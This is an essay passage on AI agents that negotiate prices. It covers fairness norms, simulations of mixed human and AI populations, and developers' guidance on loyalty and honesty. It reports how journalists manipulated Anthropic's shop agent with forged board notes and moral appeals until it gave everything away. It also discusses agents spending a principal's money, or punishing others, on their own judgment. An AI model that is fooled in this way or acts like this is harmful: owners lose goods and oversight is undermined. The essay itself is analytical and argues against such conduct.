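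Anthropic later moved the shop to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists chatted with the agent, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, first by convincing it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. The agent also ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By the end, it had lost more than $1,000.

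Neither group was typical of customers. The journalists had a story to write, and Anthropic says its employees tried to get the agent to misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Ordinary customers may be less inventive, but people in laboratory studies take advantage of cooperative machines, even ones that earn for an institution, which suggests that a shop shouldn't rely on customers' restraint.

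The two tricks call for different defences. The forged notes exploited the agent's loyalty to its principal, so it needed a way to check who was giving it orders. The appeal to communism exploited its willingness to accept a moral argument from someone whose instructions it had no duty to follow. A minimum price that neither the agent nor its customers could change would have stopped both, but it would also have ruled out the occasional exception that the owner would have wanted.

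The journalists' argument was also weaker evidence of a real objection than a refusal would have been. Refusing an offer costs a responder money, so it is good evidence that they object. Arguing with a shop's agent takes a customer only a little time, and someone who is willing to pay can do it too. If a customer calls a price unfair, the agent should consider whether they are right, but it can't treat the complaint as proof that they won't buy, and if it lowers its prices every time, customers will learn to complain.

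### When customers compare prices

Unfair prices may go unnoticed until customers compare them. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, published a test of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. More than 400 volunteers looked up the same groceries from the same stores at the same time. For some items, the highest price was 23 percent above the lowest. The differences came from pricing experiments that used software Instacart had bought a few years earlier.

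Instacart replied that it had assigned prices at random and had not used customers' personal data. The criticism continued, and the company ended the tests about two weeks after the report.

A 1986 study helps explain why random prices caused such anger. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians by telephone whether business decisions were acceptable or unfair. In one case, a hardware store raised the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars the morning after a snowstorm, and 82 percent called this unfair. In another, a grocer paid 30 cents more than usual for each head of lettuce and raised the price by the same amount, and 79 percent found this acceptable.

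Kahneman and his colleagues concluded that people think customers are entitled to the terms they are used to (the "reference transaction") and firms are entitled to their usual profit. People therefore think it is fair for a firm to raise prices to protect its profit when costs go up, but not to increase its profit just because customers need a product more.

By this standard, Instacart's higher prices were hard to defend, because supplying a carton of eggs costs a store the same for any two shoppers who order at the same moment. Once shoppers learned what others had paid, the lower price became the obvious reference point, and the higher one looked like an unexplained surcharge.

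The company's defence would be stronger against the worse accusation of exploiting customers' particular circumstances, since random prices don't do that. In another of the 1986 cases, a landlord learned that a tenant had taken a job near the house and was unlikely to move, and so raised the rent by 40 dollars a month more than planned. Of the people surveyed, 91 percent called the increase unfair. An agent that remembers a customer's earlier conversations could easily do what the landlord did, and would have a reason to if it could estimate well what each customer will pay.

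How a seller presents a price increase also affects whether people think it is fair. When a popular car was in short supply, 71 percent of respondents thought it unfair for a dealer to start charging 200 dollars above the list price. Only 42 percent objected when a dealer who had been selling at 200 dollars below the list price stopped giving the discount, even though this raised the price by the same amount. Models based only on payoffs, such as Fehr and Schmidt's, can't explain the difference, but a norm-based model can if people take the list price as the norm.

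These were answers to imaginary cases, so they don't show how many customers would have gone elsewhere. In real sales, customers' reactions are sometimes less visible than the protest against Instacart. A seller's agent that watches only for refusals and complaints would miss customers who buy less, like those in the field experiment on discounts that Xie cites.

The reference transaction may also explain why Project Deal's participants were calm. In a market where everyone haggles, people expect the same bike to sell for 38 dollars in one deal and 65 in another, but grocery shoppers expect one price for everybody. If a shop replaces its price tags with a haggling agent, the resulting price differences are therefore likely to offend customers, as Instacart's did, at least until people come to expect haggling there. If the agent can point to a real difference in cost, such as faster delivery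 or a smaller order, customers have a reason to accept paying more than their neighbours.

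## Simulations of populations that mix people and AI agents

Whether shoppers come to expect haggling depends partly on how many shops adopt it. AI agents could spread a practice like this quickly, because thousands of them may run on the same model and follow the same policy. Laboratory experiments that last an hour or two can't show how people would adapt, so researchers have simulated the process.

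### One agent's best reply and a policy for many

Suppose proposers with 100 dollars can offer either 50 or 10. Strict responders refuse 10, and lenient ones accept it. A single responder never gains by being strict, since fair proposers offer 50 either way, and refusing an offer of 10 leaves the responder with nothing.

Proposers, however, adapt to what most responders do. A proposer who offers 50 always keeps 50, while one who offers 10 keeps 90 if the responder is lenient and nothing otherwise. The low offer therefore earns more on average only if more than 50/90 of responders, or about 56 percent, are lenient. This means that a single policy governing more than 44 percent of responders can determine which offer is best for proposers. Each responder gets 10 under a lenient policy, but 50 under a strict one once proposers have adapted. Any one agent would still lose nothing by being lenient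 while the others stayed strict, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

Prompting an agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way can change what it does. In an earlier simulation that Gupta and colleagues describe, language models sharing a fishery cooperated more when the prompt warned that the lake would be empty if everyone fished above a certain amount.

### Copying whoever earns more

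In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) used the same two offers in a simulation with 100 people who only propose and 100 who only respond. Many real roles, such as employer and job applicant, are fixed in this way. The researchers added AI agents to one group or both, and every proposer played every responder.

The agents never change their strategy, but the simulated people do. From time to time, a person compares their average payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of their own group, who may be an AI agent. They copy that member's strategy with a probability of:

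1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

Here the whole sum counts as 1, and β, the strength of selection, is how much payoffs influence whom people copy. If the other member earns 10 dollars more, a payoff difference of 0.1, the person copies them about 50 percent of the time when β is 0.1, 73 percent when it is 10, and almost always when it is 100.

People also occasionally switch strategy at random (mutation). Song and colleagues assumed that mutations are so rare that each group settles on one strategy before the next mutation occurs. The population is therefore nearly always in one of four states, with proposers all fair or all unfair and responders all strict or all lenient. The researchers calculated how much time it spends in each state in the long run. Without AI agents, it spends most of its time with unfair proposers and lenient responders, and practically all of it when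 β is 1 or more.

### Generous, strict and discriminatory agents

The study compares unconditional "Samaritan" agents with conditional "Discriminatory" ones. Both labels also appear in the title of an earlier paper, *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023). A Samaritan proposer offers everyone 50, and a Samaritan responder refuses 10 from anyone. A Discriminatory proposer offers 50 to strict responders and 10 to lenient ones. The study assumes that this proposer knows in advance which responders are strict.

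Samaritan proposers were the least effective. When β was 0.1, a single one was enough to make the human proposers fair, because people were copying almost at random and the agent always made fair offers. When β was 100, Samaritan proposers had no effect. They offer strict and lenient responders the same amount, so they give responders no reason to refuse low offers from other proposers.

Samaritan responders work better because they make low offers less profitable. Discriminatory proposers work in even smaller numbers because they reward people for being strict. The table gives Song and colleagues' numbers for β = 100. The last column, calculated from their payoff formulas, shows how many agents are needed for the fairer strategy to earn more when everyone else is unfair or lenient.

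| Agents added to a group of 100 people | Reported as enough | Share of the group | Needed before the fairer strategy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritan proposers | No number | – | No number |
| Samaritan responders | 58 | 37% | More than 80 |
| Discriminatory proposers | About 8 | 7% | More than 25 |

The reported thresholds are probably too low. With 58 Samaritan responders, a low offer still earns 57 on average and a fair one only 50, so fair offers could spread only if people kept copying someone who earned less than they did. According to the model's equations, the chance that one fair proposer's strategy spreads to the whole group is about 1 in 10^299, far smaller than the chance that one lenient responder's strategy takes over a fair population, which is about 1 in 10^44. The population should therefore be unfair nearly all the time.

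Recalculating from the same equations gives tipping points of about 76 Samaritan responders and 13 Discriminatory proposers. Rounding may explain the difference from the study's figures, because ordinary computer arithmetic can barely represent a number as small as 1 in 10^299. Discriminatory proposers still do better, but they need to be more common than the study suggests.

Song and colleagues also report that mixing the two kinds of Samaritan reduces the number of agents needed. But when β is 100, the mixture needs 58 agents in total, the same number as Samaritan responders alone. Their other comparison, which varied the offers and the strength of selection, seems to favour Samaritans. The population was almost always fair in about 88 percent of the cases with Samaritans and 50 percent of those with Discriminatory proposers. However, the Samaritan cases included up to 100 agents in each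 role, while the Discriminatory cases had agents only as proposers.

### Who pays for the change

Song and colleagues acknowledge that deploying agents has costs but leave them out of the model, though the payoffs show who would bear some of them. While people keep offering 10, a strict agent earns its principal nothing, and a lenient one would earn 10 from each deal. Each refusal also costs the proposer 90. If 80 of 180 responders are strict agents, 44 percent of the surplus is lost until proposers change their offers. A principal would have little reason to pay for a strict agent alone.

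A Discriminatory proposer loses its principal no deals. It makes exactly the same offers as an agent that cared only about money and knew each responder's minimum. So the agent that spreads fairness most efficiently in this model behaves just like a seller's agent that charges each customer as much as they will pay. Fairness spreads at the expense of the lenient responders, who get 10 instead of the 50 a Samaritan would have given them.

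This can make people stricter only if they learn that strict responders get more. The simulated people can see one another's payoffs, but people in a real market often can't, as in Project Deal. If customers never compare prices, an agent that discriminates among them may keep taking more from the lenient ones.

### Fair to agents but not to each other

An earlier model shows that AI agents can also change people's behaviour in ways the agents' designers didn't intend. In Cimpeanu and Stewart's *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023), each simulated person plays both roles and can choose any offer and any minimum up to half. In the main simulations, about a tenth of people's interactions are with AI agents, and people don't know which. The agents try to offer each person exactly that person's minimum, and are more likely to accept higher offers.

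The population can end up in one of three states. Offers and minimums may rise together to a fairer level, or both may fall to zero. In the third, people raise their minimums as far as they can but offer only enough to satisfy the agents, so they refuse one another's offers and make deals only with agents. All three outcomes were common, and which one occurred depended in a complicated way on people's initial offers and minimums.

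The third outcome arises because the agents give people whatever they demand but accept less themselves. In the main simulations, the agents accepted an offer of a quarter about half the time. When Cimpeanu and Stewart made them stricter, so that it took an offer of a half to be accepted that often, people no longer ended up refusing one another. An agent that gives in to high demands may therefore do harm unless it also insists on fair offers for itself.

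### Learning agents with built-in envy and guilt

Other researchers have simulated agents that learn by trial and error instead of copying. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave such agents a version of Fehr and Schmidt's utility function. An agent lost reward when others had recently earned more than it had (envy) or less (guilt). Groups of five played two video games in which an agent could give up 1 point to make another lose 50.

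In the game Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. One envious agent in a group of five was enough to prevent overharvesting, because it fined the agents that took too much, but the fines used up much of what the group gained. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. Envy didn't help, since fining others doesn't clean the river. When all five agents felt guilt, two regularly cleaned. Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

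Later work suggests that envy's success in Harvest was fragile. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested similar inequity-averse agents in groups of seven, using a different learning method. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, and group totals averaged −1,935 points.

The same study also tested agents that couldn't see what others earned, as is usual in bargaining. Each agent estimated others' rewards from what it would have earned in their place, and considered what they could expect to earn soon. In Cleanup, groups of five such agents divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They collected only about 12 percent fewer apples than the most productive group, whose agents cared about one another's rewards but not about equality. In that group, the two poorest members did 96 percent of the cleaning and the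 poorest earned nothing. When agents could see only part of the map, however, their guesses about future earnings misled them and cooperation collapsed.

Agents that are averse to inequality can also punish the wrong agents. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) made apples worth 1.5 points to half of the agents in the game Harvest and 0.5 to the rest. Under a rule that rewarded equal earnings, the low earners targeted the high earners with a beam that temporarily removed them from the game, even though earning more didn't mean they had overharvested. This happened much less when agents compared how well each was doing relative to its own best and worst results. A bargaining agent could make the same mistake if it treated every unequal gain as a sign of bad faith.

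### Learning to punish

The envious agents punished because inequality reduced their reward. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) instead gave agents a rule and a reward for enforcing it. Groups of eight agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate one, every berry it ate was worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which berry had harmed them.

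In some groups, eating the poisonous berry visibly marked an agent as a rule-breaker. Anyone who punished a marked agent gained 15 points, while the target lost 35. With this rule, agents learned to avoid the berry more easily, and groups earned more overall despite the points lost to punishment. A second rule, against a harmless berry, helped further because it gave agents more practice at punishing.

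This is weak support for costly punishment, since the punishers made a profit. The researchers set the rewards so that punishers lost 20 points for punishing an unmarked agent but gained points if the target had broken a rule. This avoids the second-order free-rider problem by having someone else reward the punisher. A marketplace could similarly compensate agents that report cheating, but it would also have to decide correctly who had cheated, which the simulation did automatically.

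When punishers bear the cost of punishment, it helps to concentrate fines on groups that already mostly cooperate. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) compared punishers who doubled their fines in such groups with punishers who doubled them in groups where most players were free-riding. The first kind could eliminate free riders with basic fines 10 to 20 percent lower. Fines in mostly uncooperative groups used up the punishers' resources with little effect.

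### How far to trust the simulations

The simulated people in Song and colleagues' model feel no anger at low offers and only copy strategies based on how much those strategies earn. Without AI agents, they settle on low offers that people in experiments seldom make and often refuse. Song and colleagues are therefore testing whether agents could create a fairness norm where none exists, but in most markets agents would be joining people who already have one.

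Real people also learn from more than payoffs. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines how people learn rules about punishing by watching others punish. In the simulation in *Punish and Voice*, agents' motivation to follow norms strengthens or weakens with what they observe, and the paper compares the results with a laboratory public goods game. Song and colleagues' model has not been checked against a laboratory experiment.

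The results also depend heavily on the strength of selection, β. One Samaritan responder is enough when β is 0.1, but dozens are needed when it is 100, and nobody has measured which value describes people who deal with AI agents. Assuming that mutations are rare also rules out the lasting mixture of strict and lenient people that experiments find. In Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki's simulation, starting players in blocks that shared a strategy led to different results from placing them at random, even after 100,000 rounds.

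A simple calculation with real acceptance rates avoids some of these problems. Yudkowsky quotes how often people accept different splits of 10 dollars. Suppose AI agents that accept any offer join these people, and proposers can't tell them apart. Once agents make up about 6 percent of responders, offering 4 dollars earns proposers slightly more on average than an equal split, and it remains the best offer until agents make up about half. The best offer then drops straight to 1 dollar, which 80 percent of the people would refuse. This assumes that people don't change what they accept. The drop would come sooner if they became more lenient as low offers became common, and later if they became angrier and refused more.

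## Arguments over the policy an agent should follow

Suppose an agent is selling a used bicycle for someone who would rather keep it than take less than $100. Similar bicycles sell for about $150 in the area. A buyer who lives nearby would pay up to $180 for this one if they knew the market. But they can't judge bicycles and mistake this one for a much better model, so they would pay $240. The agent has worked this out from the buyer's questions.

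Experiments can help the agent predict which prices people will refuse, but they can't settle which price it should ask. The table shows what each side gains under three policies if the bicycle is worth $180 to the buyer.

| Policy | Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take as much as the buyer will accept | $240 | $140 | −$60 |
| Keep to the local norm | $150 | $50 | $30 |
| Give the buyer more than half the surplus | $120 | $20 | $60 |

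A responder who accepts an offer in the ultimatum game never ends up with less money than they started with, but the bicycle's buyer can agree to a deal that leaves them $60 worse off than no deal.

### Asking as much as the buyer will pay

The argument for asking $240 is that the agent owes the seller loyalty. The seller took on the agent to get a good price, the buyer is an adult who can look at other listings, and a discount the seller never approved gives away the seller's money. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a more general reason for loyalty. OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everybody. An agent that cut every price it thought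 too high would regularly be making such decisions.

One objection is that the buyer agrees to $240 only because of a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the deal is good for them. A defender can answer that the seller didn't cause the mistake and isn't the buyer's adviser. People often profit from knowing more than the other side, and few would bother to learn about old bicycles if they couldn't. This defense is reasonable for a human seller who happens to meet one ignorant buyer, but it is weaker for an agent that reads every message for signs of ignorance and sets its price to match, because the agent and its thousands of copies will find such buyers all the time.

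A desperate buyer, unlike an ignorant one, may know the market well. Someone who starts a job across town tomorrow may find the bicycle worth $240, and so would benefit from buying it at $230. Most people would probably still call that price unfair, as they did when a hardware store charged more for shovels after a snowstorm. The agent may ask $230 if a fair price is any price that benefits both sides, but not if a fair price shouldn't depend on how badly the other side needs the goods.

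Loyalty doesn't require taking every dollar. Lawyers owe their clients a strong duty of loyalty, but according to *Out of Bounds Negotiations Ethics*, a set of training materials for lawyers, they needn't "press for every advantage that might be realized for a client". They must still consult the client about the means they use.

Restraint may also make little difference to the principal's results. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander 2026), an article on the Swedish news site Realtid, gives figures for Anthropic's book-swapping experiment. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much. But ruthlessness could gain the principal much more in the bicycle sale, where an agent can overcharge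 a novice by $90, than in a book swap among colleagues.

### Keeping to the local norm when nobody would know

An agent that takes its price from the going rate asks the ignorant buyer and the desperate one for the same $150. It could be argued that this serves the seller too, because overcharged customers find out and don't come back. In a single sale between strangers, that argument mostly fails. Let q be the chance that the buyer checks prices before paying, and suppose that a buyer who checks walks away and nobody else wants the bicycle. Asking $240 then earns the seller an average of:

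140 × (1 − q)

Asking $150 earns a guaranteed $50. The higher price earns more on average unless the buyer checks more than about 64 percent of the time, and a buyer who can't judge bicycles and trusts the agent may well not check. The argument for the norm therefore has to rest on other people's interests, or on what the seller would want besides money.

Overcharging buyers who can't detect it harms other sellers, because buyers who hear that agents do this will distrust every agent's listing, including the honest ones. A single dishonest person does this damage once, but a pricing policy in a popular model does it in every town where people use the model. The policy stays secret only until someone compares prices, as Instacart found.

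Developers have another reason to want an agent that behaves the same whether or not anyone can see what it does. They test agents on simulated buyers to learn how the agents will treat real ones, and they learn little if an agent is fair only when it suspects that someone is watching. OpenAI's latest rules address the reverse problem, an agent that is careless because it suspects that nothing is real. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an instruction that the model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real", even when the task looks like a simulation or a test.

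The main objection is that the agent is spending $90 of the seller's money on a norm the seller never mentioned. Whether that is true depends on what the seller meant by "sell my bicycle". Some people would mean "get as much as you can", and others would be embarrassed to learn that their agent had overcharged a neighbour. Anthropic asks Claude to respect a principal's "background desiderata", meaning standards they hold without stating them, and for many sellers charging an ordinary price is probably one of these. An agent that isn't sure can ask. If the seller still wants $240, the agent then has an instruction to follow.

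Some local norms don't deserve to be followed. If sellers in the area usually charge foreigners more, an agent that copied them would spread discrimination. The agent could still charge everyone the going rate. A norm of haggling is harder, because buyers expect the first price to be too high. Asking $200 and settling at $150 would be normal in such a market, but a novice might pay the full $200. An agent that sees this can offer the novice the $150 price it would have accepted from anyone else.

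### Giving more than half

Asking $120 would suit some sellers. A charity that repairs bicycles for people on low incomes wants buyers to keep the extra $30, and so might someone selling to a neighbour's child. Large companies should arguably be generous too, since $30 usually matters more to their customers than to them.

But most agents have no money of their own to give away. If the ordinary price is $150, an agent that asks $120 without the seller's permission takes $30 from the seller, much as one that asks $240 takes $90 from the buyer. Neither the seller nor the buyer knowingly agreed to the loss. An agent that lowers its price for anyone with a sad story will also encourage buyers to tell such stories. And generosity may not earn goodwill, because people thought it more acceptable to reject a hyper-fair offer when a language model made it.

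Most of this problem goes away if the principal specifies how generous the agent may be. A charity can tell its agent to sell every bicycle for $120, so a buyer can't get a lower price with a clever story. In an experiment where the agent acts for no one, its generosity costs nobody anything, so the results are little evidence of how it would handle a principal's money.

### What the agent may tell the buyer

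Lawyers have long bargained for other people under written rules, most of which, in the United States, follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* applies Rule 4.1(a) to a client's lowest acceptable figure. The rule forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law or material fact to third parties. Under the official commentary, estimates of value and a client's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as facts, by convention. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024) describes an ethics committee's opinion that treats statements about negotiating goals and willingness to compromise the same way. Hope C. Todd, in a column for the District of Columbia Bar, writes that the rule "permits a degree of guile".

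The table applies the rule to the bicycle, as if the agent were a lawyer.

| What the agent tells the buyer | Would it break Rule 4.1? |
|---|---|
| The seller won't take less than $200 (the real limit is $100) | Ordinarily not |
| The bicycle is worth $240 | Ordinarily not |
| The same model sold for $260 last week (it didn't) | Yes |
| The brakes are new (true, but the buyer asked whether the bicycle is safe, and the agent knows the frame is cracked) | Probably |

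The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* prohibits a false statement if it makes a specific claim that someone could check, such as a cost figure. The answer about the brakes is a half-truth, and under the version of the rule that the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes, a partly true but misleading statement can count as a misrepresentation.

A lawyer generally has no duty to tell the other side relevant facts, according to the standard commentary in Kansas Courts' *Transactions with Persons other than Clients*. The exception is a material fact that the lawyer must disclose to avoid helping a client commit a crime or fraud, and even then the duty of confidentiality can take precedence. So a lawyer selling the bicycle needn't mention that others sell for $150. Ordinary law may be stricter. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* notes that a negotiator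 can be liable for fraud or misrepresentation whether or not the profession disciplines them.

Lawyers' rules fit AI agents badly, partly because a lawyer breaks Rule 4.1 only by making a statement they know is false. Language models sometimes make things up without any sign of knowing it, and an invented model year misleads a buyer as much as a deliberate lie. An agent's rule should therefore require it to check specific claims or leave them out.

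The other is bluffing. When two lawyers negotiate, each knows that "my client won't take less than $200" may not be true, so the statement deceives hardly anyone. The bicycle's buyer doesn't know this convention, and may not expect a machine to follow it. People have also had little time to learn when agents bluff. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's argument that honesty matters even more for Claude than for people, because people will need to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world". If agents bluff whenever human negotiators would, buyers will learn to ignore what agents say about prices, even when it is true.

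An agent can keep the seller's minimum price secret without lying about it. According to *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Claude may keep an operator's instructions confidential but shouldn't deceive a user about whether they exist. Similarly, an agent could say that it has a minimum price and won't reveal it. If the buyer asks whether $240 is fair, the agent can answer that it works for the seller and that the buyer should look at similar listings. This may cost the seller $90, but only because a truthful answer corrects the buyer's mistake.

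### What developers ask of their agents

Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation, and compares it to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. This guidance seems to allow keeping quiet about the $150 listings but not about the cracked frame.

The buyer's position changes if they are chatting with Claude on a bicycle shop's website. Anthropic counts both the operators who build products on Claude and the users who talk to it as principals, so the shop would be the operator and the buyer a user. Claude should pay attention to a user's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and users have some entitlements that an operator can't override. A stranger who gets a message from a private seller's agent looks more like the other party in a negotiation, to whom Claude owes less.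 Two equally ignorant buyers could therefore get different treatment from the same model, depending on how the seller had set it up. The shop's customer is both a user and the other party in a negotiation, and it isn't obvious which role should take priority. Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on settings where roles are unclear.

Claude should generally follow an operator's unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but give less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm increases. Claude should probably follow an instruction to ask $240, since shops may charge high prices, but it should not follow an instruction to hide the crack.

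OpenAI addressed similar questions, starting from human intent, when it revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised Spec is organised around five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, care, includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms. That gives an agent some reason to consider the buyer even if the seller never mentions them.

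The Spec also limits how far an agent may go on its own. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can raise what a person may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. The passage's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. In the bicycle case, the agent could tell the seller that $240 is far above the usual price and that the buyer doesn't seem to realise it. If the seller still wants to ask for $240, the agent does so and stays honest with the buyer.

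It is less certain how well the Spec protects the buyer if the seller doesn't care. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can override. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A loyal agent dealing with an honest but ignorant buyer is surely such a case.

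Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, so neither can replace a test with real bargaining. OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

### Getting the seller's instructions in writing

Anthropic seems to regard its own rules as incomplete here. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. According to Colliander's summary, two unnamed people familiar with the matter said that Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the result should be reasonable. 凤凰网 adds that the company was studying "negotiation norms" for models dealing with other models whose goals conflict with theirs, and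 that Anthropic declined to comment. The company has reportedly explored these ideas, but they may never become policy.

One idea was to have the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. The bicycle's owner could record a minimum price, whether the agent should ask the going rate or more, and when it should check back with them. The agent would then not have to guess what the owner's silence meant. However, many people would sign without reading, as they do with other terms and conditions. The owner could also agree to give up $30 of their own money, but could not authorize the agent to mislead the buyer, who has signed nothing.

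Anthropic was also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal. An agent saves its owner little work if the owner has to approve every message, but one that never asks may make commitments its principal would hate, as when Meta's agent gave out a seller's address. In the bicycle sale, it would make sense for the agent to ask before going outside the approved prices, and whenever it notices that the owner's profit depends on the buyer's mistake.

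Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers have compared agents with human intermediaries. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Such a test would be useful for an agent that can misjudge which of two books someone prefers. The broker's duty to find the best price is a less complete model for selling a bicycle, because the bicycle's buyer, unlike a client buying widely traded shares, can't see what others are paying.

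### Answering a low offer

The buyer may also go first. Not knowing what bicycles cost, they might just as easily guess too low and offer $110. The seller's minimum is $100, so accepting would leave the seller $10 better off.

A policy of accepting any gain is easy to defend. The seller prefers $110 to an unsold bicycle and never agreed to give up $10 to teach strangers about fairness. But if many agents follow this policy, buyers offer all of them less, which is the second-order free-rider problem again. No single seller can prevent that by refusing low offers, so it seems wrong to make one lose money trying. The company that runs the agents could set a common policy, with the sellers' knowledge. But if its agents represented most of the sellers in a city, a shared rule against low offers would work much like an agreed minimum price, and competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing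 on prices.

An agent could instead refuse whatever its principal would refuse. Some people would rather give a bicycle away than sell it to someone who made an insulting offer, and they are entitled to give up the money. But it is hard to know what they would do. People who name a minimum in advance set stricter limits than people who see a real offer, and an owner who is furious at $110 tonight may be glad of it next week. An agent that refused because the owner would probably be angry would be making the kind of guess about the owner's decision that the Model Spec warns against. For a single sale like this one, it can forward the offer and ask. Copying the principal's likely refusals is more useful when an agent handles hundreds of small purchases, provided the principal can see the refusals afterwards and correct them.

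A published rule has an advantage over both, because a refusal, even a randomised one, deters low offers only if buyers know about it in advance. Rules are also harder to argue with. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but makes an exception where "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". The journalists who talked a shop's agent into giving everything away were exploiting the lack of such commitments.

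If an agent publishes its owner's minimum price, buyers will offer exactly that. The agent can avoid this by publishing a rule that doesn't depend on the minimum. For example, it might refuse any offer more than a fifth below recent local sale prices, and show the buyer those sales. If bicycles were selling for $150, it would refuse $110 and accept $120. The sales would show the buyer that $110 was too low, and also that $240 is far too much. But if no better offer came, the owner would lose $10 because of the rule, so the owner should be able to switch it off.

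The buyer may have guessed low in good faith, so the agent's best reply to $110 is probably a counteroffer with the listings attached. An agent that refuses outright, or at random, treats an honest mistake as an attempt to exploit someone. Either kind of refusal makes more sense when the other side can't make another offer or keeps making the same low one.

### Whether an agent should punish

Refusing a low offer at least avoids a poor deal, whereas punishing someone means spending money only to make them worse off. For example, a marketplace might let a seller pay $10 to have $30 deducted from the account of a buyer who agreed to pay $150 and didn't turn up.

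A serious argument for letting agents punish unfair behavior is that people would rather leave punishment to others, so there is often too little of it. Agents could make up the shortage. They don't get tired or fear retaliation, and thousands of owners could each pay a few cents toward the punishment. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, the option to punish greatly increased what groups contributed to a shared pool. People also seem willing to let a machine refuse an unfair offer, though this doesn't mean they would let it fine them.

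The $10 belongs to the owner, who gets nothing in return for it if they never meet this buyer again. The owner can agree to spend it, but an agent that decides by itself is giving away the owner's money for the public's benefit.

Mistakes are a bigger problem, even for an agent that makes few of them. If 50 of 1,000 buyers are cheats, an agent that catches 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly accuses 5 percent of the honest buyers will fine 45 cheats and about 48 innocent people, whose buses were late or whose messages got lost. The cheats lose about $1,350 in total and the innocent people about $1,425. If the agent wrongly accuses only 1 percent of honest buyers, innocent people still make up about one in six of those it fines. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake about the same person, who could be fined repeatedly for writing in an unusual way.

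Agents may also enforce the wrong norms. An agent that learned its norms from people in a place where antisocial punishment is common could start fining sellers who charge too little. Language models have punished nearly equal splits almost as severely as unequal ones, so they haven't shown the judgment to avoid this.

Defenders of punishment could reply that a marketplace can fix these faults by requiring evidence, hearing appeals and paying the costs from its own fees. That is a good argument for a marketplace to run an enforcement system, perhaps with agents doing some of the work. In that case the marketplace is the principal, it spends its own money, and its users have accepted the rules. The argument doesn't justify letting every seller's agent hand out fines.

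A seller's agent can respond more mildly by no longer dealing with the buyer who didn't turn up, or by asking for a deposit next time. A wrongly suspected buyer then misses out on one bicycle or waits a day for a refund. Similarly, Anthropic says Claude should be courteous to other AI agents if they are courteous too, and can treat them with suspicion once it becomes clear that they are adversarial or mean harm. Suspicion protects the principal without punishing the other side, but Colliander reports that Anthropic doesn't want its agents to become "paranoid" about one another.

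Withdrawing is no longer mild if all the agents share a list of people to avoid, since anyone listed by mistake may be unable to buy anything. Reporting the buyer to the marketplace is safer, as long as the agent reports only what it saw, the buyer can respond, and someone with the authority to decide makes the decision. That is also closer to how the Turkana deal with deserters, whom the community judges before anyone punishes them. An agent that isn't allowed to punish shouldn't get another agent to do it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's Spec now forbids getting around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action.

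### How an agent should take punishment

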